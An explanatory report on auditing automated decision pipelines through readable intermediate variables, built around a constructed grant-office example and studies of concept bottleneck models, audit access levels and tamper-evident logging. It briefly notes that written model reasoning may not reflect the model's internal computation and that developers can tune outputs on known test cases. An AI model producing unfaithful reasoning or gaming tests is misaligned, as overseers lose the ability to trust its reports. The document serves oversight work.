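# Auditing automated decision pipelines through interpretable intermediate representations

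## What an auditor can check inside a decision pipeline

An automated decision pipeline is a sequence of stages that turns an input, such as an application file or a medical scan, into a decision, a class label or a score. Many pipelines first turn the input into values that a person can read, such as "in rent arrears: yes", and then compute the result from those values. The values that one stage passes to the next form an intermediate representation, and each named value is an intermediate variable. An audit is a systematic, independent process of gathering evidence about a system or organisation, evaluating it against a stated standard and reporting the result. Auditors who can see the intermediate variables can check how a pipeline reached a result as well as the result itself.

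Much auditing has had to be done without access to intermediate representations. In a black-box audit, the auditor submits inputs and sees only the outputs. *Data Patching* (2026) traces the method to civil-rights studies of housing and employment, and says researchers have since used it to study subjects such as price steering, discrimination in advertising and the accuracy of facial analysis.

### Two stages and a grant office

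A reading stage g turns the input x into variables, c = g(x), and a decision stage f turns those variables into the result, y = f(c), so y = f(g(x)). The notation comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which uses it for image classifiers, but it fits any pipeline with these two stages. The decision rule f may be a line of code, a table of points or another neural network. In this formula, x can affect y only through c, and most of what an auditor can learn from the variables depends on that.

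From here on, this report uses a constructed example of a system that decides on hardship grants. Its reading stage processes an application file (payslips, a landlord's letters, a household form) and records three yes/no variables: low income, rent arrears, and dependent child. Its decision stage approves the grant if the applicant has a low income and also has rent arrears, a dependent child, or both.

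| Low income | Rent arrears | Dependent child | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

These eight rows are the entire rule, so an auditor can check every case the decision stage could receive. A complete table is impossible for the reading stage because people could send in an unlimited variety of files, so an auditor has to test that stage on samples.

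### What the outputs leave open

Suppose an applicant with a low income and three months of unpaid rent is refused. The reading stage may have missed the landlord's letter or mistaken a yearly income for a monthly one, or a programmer may have written "and" where the policy has "or". Each fault needs a different repair, but an auditor who sees only files and decisions cannot tell which one occurred, because five different rows end in a refusal.

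Other faults do not show up in the outputs. Flipping each of the three variables in turn, in each of the eight rows, gives 24 possible single misreadings, and only ten of them change the result. If a family has a low income, rent arrears and a child, the system can overlook the child and still approve. The error does no harm until the office changes its rule or the system makes the same mistake with a family whose rent is paid up.

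Researchers who test commercial chatbots face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses the term "middle layers" for the components between a language model and the answer on the screen, such as routing, retrieval and post-processing. When a chatbot's behaviour changes, outside researchers cannot tell whether the cause was a new model, revised instructions or a change in one of those layers.

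Black-box audits are still useful, and for some purposes they may be all an auditor needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits under different levels of access. One task, run on 1,650 small classifiers, was to estimate how much a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups. More queries and computing power improved these estimates more than access to the internals did. But access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who reports the model's response to a different input instead of the real response. The internals in these experiments were raw activations, which no person can read, so the results are evidence about the value of seeing inside a system, but not about how much readable names add.

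### From the decision back to the file

Named variables let an auditor trace a decision back to evidence in the input. Suppose the office has approved a grant and an auditor wants to know on what grounds. The record for the case shows yes, yes, no, and the table turns those values into an approval, a step anyone can repeat by hand. The auditor can then check the variables. "In rent arrears: yes" is a statement about a household, so the auditor can look in the file for the letter or bank statement that supports it, and will notice if there is none. Nobody can check directly why the system approved the grant, so the auditor instead checks a calculation and a few statements of a kind that people already know how to check. An after-the-fact explanation, which is computed separately from the process that made the decision, might use the same words, but the system did not use them to reach the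 decision.

Under *Auditing Standard No. 15* of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company audits, the reliability of evidence from inspecting records depends on the nature and source of the record. The same caution applies to records inside a decision pipeline. Because the grant system itself generated the entry "in rent arrears: yes", the entry is good evidence of what the decision stage received but much weaker evidence that anyone owes rent.

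The variables can locate a fault only as precisely as the checkpoints divide the pipeline. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) proposes that developers build readable checkpoints into language-model systems so that people can trace a bad outcome to the step responsible. Yang also argues that one checkpoint is too few for a language model, because it shows only one cross-section of a long computation. The grant office has a single checkpoint. If the record shows "rent arrears: no" for a tenant who is plainly in arrears, the auditor knows that the reading stage failed, but not whether it skipped the letter or misread a date. The auditor can reopen the case on that evidence, but fixing the model would probably require more detail.

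### Three questions

Readable variables open up three questions that an auditor of inputs and outputs cannot separate.

1. Is each variable true of the case?
2. Does the result depend on the variables alone?
3. Is the rule acceptable?

An auditor can partly check whether the recorded values are true by comparing them with what a trained reviewer finds in the same files. But a reading stage could record "rent arrears" for everyone in a poor district and be right most of the time. A tenant there who always pays on time would then get a false "yes" that no letter in the file explains. So the auditor also needs to know whether the variable responds to the evidence a person would accept for it, a property called grounding.

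The result may also depend on information outside the record. If a programmer feeds the applicant's postcode into the decision stage as well, the record still shows three answers, but the table no longer determines the result. The technical literature calls information leakage when it reaches the decision through or around the variables but is not contained in their named values.

The rule is a different problem because measurement cannot settle whether it is right. The table shows that a pensioner with a low income, no arrears and no child is refused even if every variable is true and nothing leaks. Whether that refusal is right depends on the law and on what the grant is for.

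A pipeline can pass on any two of these and fail on the third. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that auditors can read only part of the decision rule in the recommendation system of the social network X. A language model labels each post once, the system stores the label, and filters apply it. The company published the filters in full, but auditors can't see in comparable detail how the model arrives at its labels, and they may get a different label if they run it again on the same post. They also can't tell from the published code which features affect recommendations, because a feature can exist in the pipeline without affecting them. Whether it does depends on the production system as a whole. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) similarly concludes that when tools attach readable labels to a model's internals, auditors should test those labels before treating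 them as explanations.

### Readable variables in real systems

Credit scorecards most closely resemble the grant table. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, now computes a score between 100 and 999 by adding up points for twelve criteria. According to SCHUFA, someone with no payment default on record gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 one year after settlement and 152 after two. The rule is not purely additive, because SCHUFA issues no score while a default is outstanding. A bank then uses the score as one of several variables in its own decision pipeline.

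People dispute their SCHUFA scores even though SCHUFA calls the score completely transparent. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), draws on complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. One person disputed the accuracy of a recorded value, the age of their home address, and said that SCHUFA would correct it only if they presented a registration certificate, which costs money. Others accepted the values but objected to the rule, asking why moving house should count or why an old credit card should earn points (SCHUFA awards up to 81 for one held fifteen years or longer). Some could not find out which criteria had lowered their score. The advice centres selected striking cases, so the report doesn't show how common such complaints are, but it is good evidence that people can understand a rule and still reject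 it.

In a scorecard most variables come from stored records. A concept bottleneck model has to find them in an image. It is a neural network that learns to predict named concepts first and to derive its label from them. Koh and colleagues built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and another that identifies 200 bird species through 112 attributes such as wing colour. The recipe is simple. They took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have as many units as there are concepts, and added a penalty for every concept the network gets wrong. If c* and y* stand for the correct concepts and the correct label, the version that trains both stages together minimises

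L(f(g(x)), y*) + λ · Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ*)

where each L measures an error, the sum runs over the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model turns back into an ordinary classifier with nothing to tie its units to their names.

This design is attractive because a person can correct the intermediate values. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that one value and rerun the decision stage. This works because the label depends on the image only through the concepts. As Koh and colleagues point out, if the model predicts the label from the image and the concepts together, the image also affects the label directly, and nobody can change one concept in isolation. They also warn that such an edit shows only how the model's output depends on a recorded value, not whether the concept causes the disease.

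The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays but did on the birds, where the jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. However, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model relies on the concepts it displays. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tested several variants on the same bird photographs, including one that keeps a hidden list of numbers behind each displayed concept score. This variant named the species correctly 76.9% of the time, while a simple classifier given only the displayed scores managed 69.7%, so some of the model's information was evidently not in the scores. Blurring the body part a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. An auditor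 inspecting those scores would have learned little about what the model was using. Ordinary training does not rule this out. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) observes that a component that predicts a concept may encode other things as well. Some later models take their concept labels from a model that matches images to text instead of from people. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), such labels are only as reliable as the image-text model.

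An intermediate representation can also be a picture. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for triage at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One network turned a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map that assigned each point to one of 15 classes of tissue, disease sign or image flaw. A second network used the map to suggest one of four referrals, from urgent to observation only. On 997 patients, 5.5% of the system's suggestions were wrong, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists working from the same scans. A network that went straight from scan to referral also had a 5.5% error rate, so using a readable map did not measurably reduce accuracy.

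The map helped the team find the cause of errors when they switched to another manufacturer's scanner. The error rate rose to 46.6%, and the maps showed that the first network had labelled unfamiliar structures as extra layers of the retina. The team retrained that network with 152 additional scans and left the referral network unchanged. Errors fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients. The test was small, but the drop is far too large to be chance, and it shows that the fault was in the first network. The referral rule remained opaque because it was also a neural network. A clinician could inspect the map and disagree with it, but could not look up why a given map led to "urgent". De Fauw and colleagues also noted that the map, which has one label per point, might not contain all the information needed for other diagnoses.

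Evaluation metrics can have the same structure. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to medical searches against 41,180 criteria, sending each criterion to a language model in a separate request. Each "met" or "not met" verdict is an intermediate variable, and a points calculation turns these verdicts into a score.

Written reasoning fits the notation least well. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a content policy and a piece of content, write out reasoning that developers can review to understand the decision, and then give a classification. The model can still use the content when it classifies it, so the result has the form f(x, c) rather than f(c), which is the side channel that Koh and colleagues warned about. Yang therefore classes written reasoning as readable only at the boundary of the computation,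 and cites evidence that the written steps do not faithfully reflect what happens inside. On that view, an auditor who finds a bad step in the text has grounds to reject the answer but cannot trace that step to the computation that produced it.

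## Setting the audit's scope, standard and access

Before an audit begins, someone has to decide what standard to measure the system against, which parts of it to examine, who will do the work and what they may see. Those choices limit what the audit can find. If a grant office shows the auditor only its written procedures, the auditor can't discover that the reading stage overlooks landlords' letters. Most guidance on these choices comes from research on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions through which organisations and states control AI systems. Little of this research covers intermediate variables, so its categories need some adapting to fit an audit of them.

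### A standard to measure against

An auditor has to compare a system with a law, a technical standard, or the organisation's own published principles. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a department or a technical system. The organisation may choose principles that go beyond the law, and the auditor then checks whether it follows them, not whether they are good principles.

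Whoever writes the standard has to define words like "fair", which has several conflicting definitions. Suppose 60% of applicants in one district meet the grant policy, but only 30% in another. If the office applies its policy without error, it approves twice the share of applicants in the first district. That breaks demographic parity, a definition of fairness that requires equal approval rates across groups. An auditor can report that the office applied its policy correctly and that approval rates were unequal, but the standard has to specify whether the unequal rates count as a failure. Mökander and colleagues accept that auditing can't settle such conflicts, but they expect it to expose them, so that an organisation has to defend its choice in public.

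Some audits also look for problems that no standard covers. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with predefined requirements, from risk audits, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and how it could do harm. They argue that compliance audits alone can't give enough assurance about language models, because these models have so many uses and standards for them were still missing. The grant system has a single use and a written policy, so a compliance audit can achieve more there. But if its reading stage runs on a language model, that stage might skip every letter that isn't in the office's own language. The policy probably has no clause forbidding this, so the auditor also needs some time for open-ended questions.

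### Which part of the system to examine

The main hope behind ethics-based auditing is that open and regular procedures can reveal the causal chain behind an automated decision, and so show who should answer for any harm. This is plausible for the organisational part of the chain, since minutes and contracts can show who chose the three grant variables, who approved the rule and who bought the software. But even perfect minutes would not explain why the system recorded "rent arrears: no" for a tenant who owes three months' rent. In their 2021 paper, Mökander and colleagues at one point speak of revealing only parts of the chain, and they list the opacity of complex models among the limits of auditing. The recorded variables supply one of the missing parts, between the file and the decision.

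The same paper recommends combining three kinds of audit. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind decisions, in this case why the office bases grants on income, arrears and children. A code audit reviews the source code. An impact audit examines the effects of the decisions, in this case how many families the office wrongly refuses and how badly they suffer as a result.

A code audit of the grant office's decision stage would take minutes, since the whole rule fits in eight rows. The reading stage is harder to audit this way. If it is a neural network, its code describes how to multiply and add numbers, but its behaviour depends on millions of learned values that nobody can read. For such systems, the 2023 paper on language models replaces code review with questions about the design, the training data and the results on standard tests. Comparing recorded variables with the evidence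 in the files resembles a code audit in its purpose, which is to learn how the system reached its result. But it does this by testing the output of an inner stage, so it doesn't fit fully into any of these categories.

The 2023 paper also divides audits by layer, because one company usually trains a language model and others build products on it. For example, the grant office might have bought the model for its reading stage from a supplier.

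- A governance audit covers the supplier's organisation: how it manages quality and risk, what records it keeps of the model's development, and who is responsible for what.
- A model audit covers the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, its truthfulness, and how easily outsiders can extract its training data.
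- An application audit covers the grant system itself. The auditor checks whether its purpose is lawful and within the uses that the supplier intended, and then how it affects applicants, both before launch and afterwards.

Each layer supplies evidence to the others. If the model audit finds that the model often misreads handwritten dates, the application auditor checks whether the grant office has allowed for this, perhaps by sending handwritten letters to a clerk. Logs from the grant system go back to the supplier, which can use them to improve the model and correct its documentation. The governance auditor checks that the supplier has a procedure for doing so. Named variables make this exchange more useful, because a supplier can do much more with a report that the model misses arrears in handwritten letters than with a report that 5% of refusals were wrong.

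An audit of intermediate variables belongs in the application layer, because a variable such as "in rent arrears" has a precise meaning only under the office's own policy. In their three-layered approach, Mökander and colleagues say that an application audit typically needs only low levels of access, such as seeing inputs and outputs and reading published information. An auditor with that access would not see the intermediate variables, so auditing an application through them requires more access than the approach assigns to that layer.

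The 2021 paper derives seven criteria for a workable audit from earlier tools and frameworks. The audit should be holistic, treating the software as part of the organisation around it; traceable, so that others can follow up on who decided what; and accountable, so that misconduct leads to proportionate sanctions. It should be strategic, with policies and incentives that support the organisation's ethical aims, and dialectic, with auditors and staff working through problems together. It should also be continuous and lead to changes in the design. Named variables help most with traceability and redesign, but they do not ensure that anyone fixes the problems an audit finds.

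The same paper includes the constraint that reductive explanations always lose information, and that turning social life into numbers removes local knowledge and context. This applies especially to intermediate variables. The grant system records "rent arrears: yes" both for a tenant who owes one month to a patient landlord and for a tenant with an eviction date. Every entry can be correct while the record omits what matters most to the second tenant. An auditor who only checks whether the entries are true will miss this, so the scope should include checking what the variables leave out.

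### What happened at AstraZeneca

Few researchers have observed an audit of this kind from the inside. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes 12 months spent observing AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, as it prepared for and went through one. The company had published five principles for its use of data and AI in November 2020, and in the last quarter of 2021 an outside firm examined how closely it followed them. The researchers sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

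AstraZeneca had trouble deciding what the audit should cover. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would cause the audit to miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared new paperwork for methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. AstraZeneca ended the argument by listing examples instead of defining AI. The scope excluded a statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis but included an automated test that sorts patients into the arms of a clinical trial, because that test affects people.

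This worked for managers who needed to know whether the principles applied to them, but it did not produce a complete inventory of the company's AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to pick the projects they would examine in depth. Under such an arrangement, a company could put forward its tidiest projects without the auditors knowing. Mökander and Floridi do not report that AstraZeneca did so. The grant office should let the auditor draw the sample from a complete list of cases.

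AstraZeneca's auditors interviewed decision-makers and reviewed sample documents. They tested no models and reviewed no source code, data sets or outputs. One employee whose project the auditors had asked about said of their interest in documentation, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach as less intrusive than a code audit and useful for improving future systems. But they concede that it can verify only claims about how a company manages quality, not about how its systems affect people over time. The employee's objection had some merit, because the same audit at the grant office could confirm that someone had signed off the definition of "rent arrears" but not whether the system applies it.

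The auditors also asked how AstraZeneca had collected and cleaned its training data, but for systems bought from outside, neither they nor the company's staff could fully find out. One participant had tried to get a partner's data and failed. Mökander and Floridi conclude that a company should apply the same requirements to bought systems as to its own and include them in its purchasing process, since otherwise it may outsource its most sensitive projects.

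Even this relatively light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, on top of the work of roughly four full-time staff who had coordinated the company's AI governance during 2020 and 2021. The researchers did not try to measure whether any of this work made the company's AI systems safer or fairer. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research through a studentship. A companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), follows the company for two years, and three of its authors worked in the AstraZeneca office that helped shape the governance they describe. Neither paper is disinterested, but the findings about scope and suppliers do not flatter the company, which makes them easier to believe.

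Interviews with practitioners suggest that AstraZeneca's difficulties were common. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) draws on interviews with 34 people who coordinate or carry out AI ethics audits, at 23 organisations in seven countries. The audits followed the planning, performing and reporting stages of a financial audit, but tended to lack outside reporting, serious involvement of the people affected, and any measure of success. Auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability and neglected other principles. They complained of vague regulations, too few staff and a lack of data infrastructure.

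The interviews took place between April and August 2022, before the EU adopted its AI Act, and only about a third of the people invited took part. Nearly all the work concerned private companies, so a public grant office might differ. The complaint about infrastructure still applies, because even a willing office can't give an auditor intermediate variables it never stored.

### Who audits, and who pays

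*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known procedure for an internal audit, which a team inside the company carries out in five stages before launch. The auditors first set the scope by reviewing what the product is for and whom it could harm. They then map the people involved, collect documents such as descriptions of the model and its data, and test the system. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and plan how to reduce the risks. An internal team can reach engineers and records that an outsider may never see, and it can stop a bad product before anyone uses it.

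Internal auditors also work for the organisation they are judging. Mökander and colleagues want outside auditors at all three layers. They warn that internal auditors run a higher risk of collusion, and that managers may ignore findings that threaten the business. *Outsider Oversight* similarly criticises legal measures such as the EU's data protection regulation and the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act, which tend to focus on audits that the targeted companies commission, carry out, pay for and control.

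Hiring an outside firm only partly solves the problem, because the firm needs its clients' goodwill to stay in business. As alternatives, Mökander and colleagues consider government agencies, industry bodies funded by members' fees, non-profits funded by grants and donations, and international organisations. Each has a weakness. A government agency, for instance, would be more independent but might be slow.

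Complete separation from the audited organisation also creates problems, because an auditor with no cooperation from the grant office would have to guess what the variables mean. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) finds the same tension in financial auditing, which requires independence but works best when both parties cooperate. Companies handle it by giving managers, internal auditors and external auditors separate duties. His review also repeats a warning from the accounting scholar Michael Power that the primary function of a financial audit is to produce comfort. Safety audits can similarly create unearned confidence when they become box-ticking exercises.

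### What the auditor may see

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

- With black-box access, auditors submit inputs and see outputs.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of what happens inside, such as the activity of certain neurons or the probability of each possible output.
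- With white-box access, they see everything in the system, including its learned values, and can train it further to bring out hidden abilities.
- Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding information, such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access is not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss rare failures. They can't study components separately, so they can't distinguish a filter's effects from those of the model behind it. Developers who know the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A system may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased. The grant system could approve the same share of applicants in two districts because it invents rent arrears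 in one and overlooks incomes above the limit in the other.

Much of their case for white-box access concerns stronger attacks on large models and the search for dangerous hidden abilities, which matter little to a grant office. Their argument about components is highly relevant, though, because an auditor can't tell from a refusal alone which stage went wrong.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, say that every auditor should get at least black-box access. They value it because the company keeps its trade secrets, the auditor need not see private training data, and the same tests work efficiently on systems with quite different designs. To decide what more an auditor should get, they propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor looks for evidence strong enough to reject a starting assumption, such as that the system obeys the law.

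"Insufficient" and "the minimum" are compatible, so the two papers disagree less than their wording suggests. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Black-box access is enough to check whether the grant office approves men and women at equal rates, provided the auditor knows each applicant's gender. But the auditor has to see the variables to check whether the office refused someone because it overlooked a letter. In the simulations by Goyal and colleagues, the value of seeing the internals also varied with the task. Companies have their own interest in how much access auditors get. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

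An audit of intermediate variables draws on several of the four kinds of access rather than matching one exactly. Seeing the recorded values is a form of grey-box access, and reading the eight-row table amounts to white-box access to the decision stage. The written definition of "rent arrears" and the instructions for the reading stage count as outside-the-box information. The auditor may never need the neural network's learned values to check whether the entries are true, but finding hidden information may require more access.

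Listing what the auditor may see at each stage is safer than relying on labels such as "white-box access", which authors use differently. Casper and colleagues use the term to mean access to the model. Mökander and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on language models, adopt a scheme in which it also includes access to staff, facilities and the history of the project, so two auditors could both claim white-box access after seeing very different things.

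If the grant office's supplier refuses to share its model, it could still accept an arrangement like the one Casper and colleagues describe, in which auditors run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy its learned values. The office's applicants also need protection, because their files contain payslips and family details, and Mökander and colleagues point out that an audit can itself expose sensitive data.

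### How confident the auditor can be

An audit report should make clear what evidence its conclusion rests on, because two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, in which auditors at higher levels have more access and take less on trust.

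| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Outputs of several model versions, with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of the company's own statements |
| 2, moderate | Parts of the models' internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
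| 3, high | All models, training data and detailed logs, and any process or decision | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, with several separately chosen teams | Continuous | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

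Levels 1 to 4 differ largely in how well they guard against deception. Auditors at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to catch fraud. Mökander and colleagues give an example of fraud from another industry, in which Volkswagen installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests. At level 2, auditors check that the model they examine is the one the company deploys, and they rerun a sample of its internal tests.

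The rules on independence also get stricter at each level. At level 1, Brundage and colleagues ask for ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. At level 2, they add waiting periods for people who move between the company and the auditor, and they want auditors not to depend on one client for their income. At level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of that year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. Several of them work at organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations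 would gain from more demand for audits. Readers should therefore be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but have little reason to doubt their account of what each kind of access can reveal.

The levels do not transfer directly to a grant office, which does not need hardware inspections. Because its decision rule is so short, the office can easily give an auditor full access to that stage, which no developer of a large model can do. But this access doesn't prove that the live system uses the rule, or that the stored variables produced the decision. The last column is worth copying for an audit of any system, because it lists what the auditor took on trust and so lets readers judge the conclusion for themselves.

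Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw adverse inferences, as existing financial standards allow. They prefer to judge a company as a whole, since parts that are sound individually can still combine into an unsafe system.

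### A scope statement for the grant office

The grant office and its auditor can put all these choices on one page and sign it before the auditor opens any file. Signing first matters most for the error limit, because once the results are in, the office could pick a limit it already meets. In this constructed example, the auditor comes from a regional public audit office, and the reading stage runs on a language model from an outside supplier.

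| Item | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Claims to test | The three recorded variables are true; the decision depends on them alone; the decision stage applies the written policy. |
| System | The version in use from 1 January to 31 March, from the arrival of a file to the decision. |
| Standard | The grant policy: approve if the household has a low income and also has rent arrears, a dependent child, or both. |
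| Definitions | Low income: monthly net household income below the policy's limit. Rent arrears: at least one month's rent unpaid on the day of application. Dependent child: a child under 18 who lives in the household. |
| Error limit | A variable fails if its recorded value differs from the reviewers' finding in more than 12 of 400 files. A single decision that contradicts the table also counts as a failure. |
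| Cases | The auditor draws 400 files at random from the complete list of applications decided in those three months. |
| Access to the reading stage | Original files, recorded variables, the instructions to the language model, and a copy of the system that accepts test files. The supplier does not share the model's learned values. |
| Access to the decision stage | The full code, every input it receives, and permission to change a variable and rerun the stage. |
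| Other access | Interviews with two clerks and the developer; the results of the office's own tests. |
| Group comparisons | By sex, age and district. The files do not record ethnicity, so the auditor can draw no conclusion about it. |
| Open-ended work | Five days for problems that the standard does not mention, including hardship that the three variables fail to capture. |
| Outside the scope | Whether the policy is just; how the supplier trained its model. |
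| Auditor and payment | The regional audit office pays from its own budget. Nobody on the team has worked for the grant office or the supplier in the past two years. |
| Taken on trust | The test copy behaves like the live system. The list of applications is complete, apart from one week that the auditor compares with the register of incoming post. |
| Refused requests | The report names each one, and the auditor treats any claim that depends on it as unverified. |
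| Reporting | The office receives the full report and the public a summary without personal data. The office reopens every case in which the auditor finds an error that changed the decision. |
| Expiry | The findings lapse when the office changes the model, its instructions or the decision rule, and after 12 months in any case. |

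## Obtaining the records behind each decision

The scope statement gives the auditor access to the recorded variables in 400 cases, but that helps only if the grant office saved them when it made each decision. Running the files through the system again is a poor substitute because the supplier may have updated the model since then. In that case, a new run would show the values the current version produces, not those the earlier version produced when the applicant was refused.

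### What to save

A record has to let someone else repeat each step. For a two-stage pipeline, that means saving the input, the exact version of each stage, the variables that passed between them, the result, and anything a person changed. Here is a full record of a hypothetical case in which a tenant has a low income and three months of unpaid rent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | No. 0417, 17 February, 10:42 |
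| Input | 6 documents, 14 pages, kept in the case archive; hash 9f3a…c1 |
| Reading stage | Supplier's model, version 4.2; office instructions, version 12; all settings that affect the output |
| Low income | 0.97, rounded to yes |
| Rent arrears | 0.41, rounded to no |
| Dependent child | 0.06, rounded to no |
| Rounding rule | Yes from 0.50 upwards |
| Values the decision stage received | yes, no, no |
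| Decision rule | Version 3; hash 52be…07 |
| Result | Refuse |
| Human change | 19 February, clerk 12: rent arrears changed from no to yes, because the landlord's letter on page 9 lists three unpaid months |
| Result after the change | Approve; letter sent 19 February |
| Previous record | No. 0416; hash e810…4d |

A hash is a short string computed from a file with a standard formula. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and if the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string. The hash lets the auditor confirm that the file in the archive is the one the system processed. The auditor can't recover a deleted file from its hash, so the office also has to keep the files until the audit is over.

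The record includes the variables before rounding because 0.41 and 0.02 both become "no", but 0.41 suggests that the model found some sign of arrears and that a slightly lower threshold would have changed the decision. The values that the decision stage received should be on a separate line, because if a programmer passes on 0.41 instead of "no", that stage gets more information than the three answers contain.

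The clerk's correction must not overwrite the original value. Suppose the system misreads rent arrears in 20 of the 400 sampled files and clerks correct 15 of them. If the corrections replace the original entries, the auditor finds only five errors and passes the variable, even though the actual 20 errors exceed the scope statement's limit of 12.

### Running decisions again

In a replay, the auditor reruns past cases and compares the results with the log. Replay works best one stage at a time. The decision stage always produces the same output from the same three values, so any mismatch is a finding. Because the rule is short, the auditor can replay every case from the three months in seconds instead of relying on the sample.

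The reading stage is harder to replay because a language model can give slightly different outputs for the same file, even with fixed settings. The auditor should first run a few files ten times each to learn how much the scores normally vary. If the rent arrears score for case 0417 ranges from 0.38 to 0.44, the logged 0.41 is credible. If it is near 0.9 every time, something is wrong with the log or the copy of the system. If it ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, the log may be accurate, but the applicant's grant depended on chance.

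A random sample of 400 records will probably expose widespread tampering but may miss rare cases. The chance that the sample contains no false records is about 2% (0.99⁴⁰⁰) if 1% of all records are false, and about 67% if one in a thousand is.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the variables are true, because a system that overlooks a landlord's letter will probably overlook it again on replay. The office could also have created the whole log last week by running the test copy on old files. That log would replay perfectly even if the live system had done something else in February. To guard against this, the auditor can compare the log with the letters that applicants received at the time.

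### Commitments and proofs

A cryptographic commitment is a stronger safeguard against rewriting. The office publishes a hash of a record now and reveals the record later, and anyone can then check that the two match. The three answers have only eight possible combinations, so an outsider could hash all eight and find the one that matches before the record is revealed. To prevent this, the office adds a long random number to each record before hashing it.

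Each record in the example also contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old record changes every later hash. If the office sends the latest hash to the regional audit office every evening, it can't rewrite February's records in April without being caught. But the office can still enter a false value in February or leave a case out, because the hashes only show whether records were changed later.

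A zero-knowledge proof can help the auditor check a model that the supplier keeps secret, which a commitment alone can't do. Such a proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The supplier first commits to the model's learned values. For each case, it then proves that a model matching the commitment produces the recorded variables when run on the file with the recorded hash. The auditor no longer has to trust that the test copy behaves like the live system for those cases. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, suggest using such proofs to reconcile auditing with confidentiality, but leave the details to future work.

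Producing a proof typically takes far more computing than running the model, so a supplier might offer one only for a sample of cases. The proof covers only the calculation, so it would still hold if a payslip were forged or if the model had learned to record arrears for everyone in a poor district. It also does not show that the office sent the applicant the proven result, so the auditor has to check that result against the letter.

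### Explanations computed afterwards

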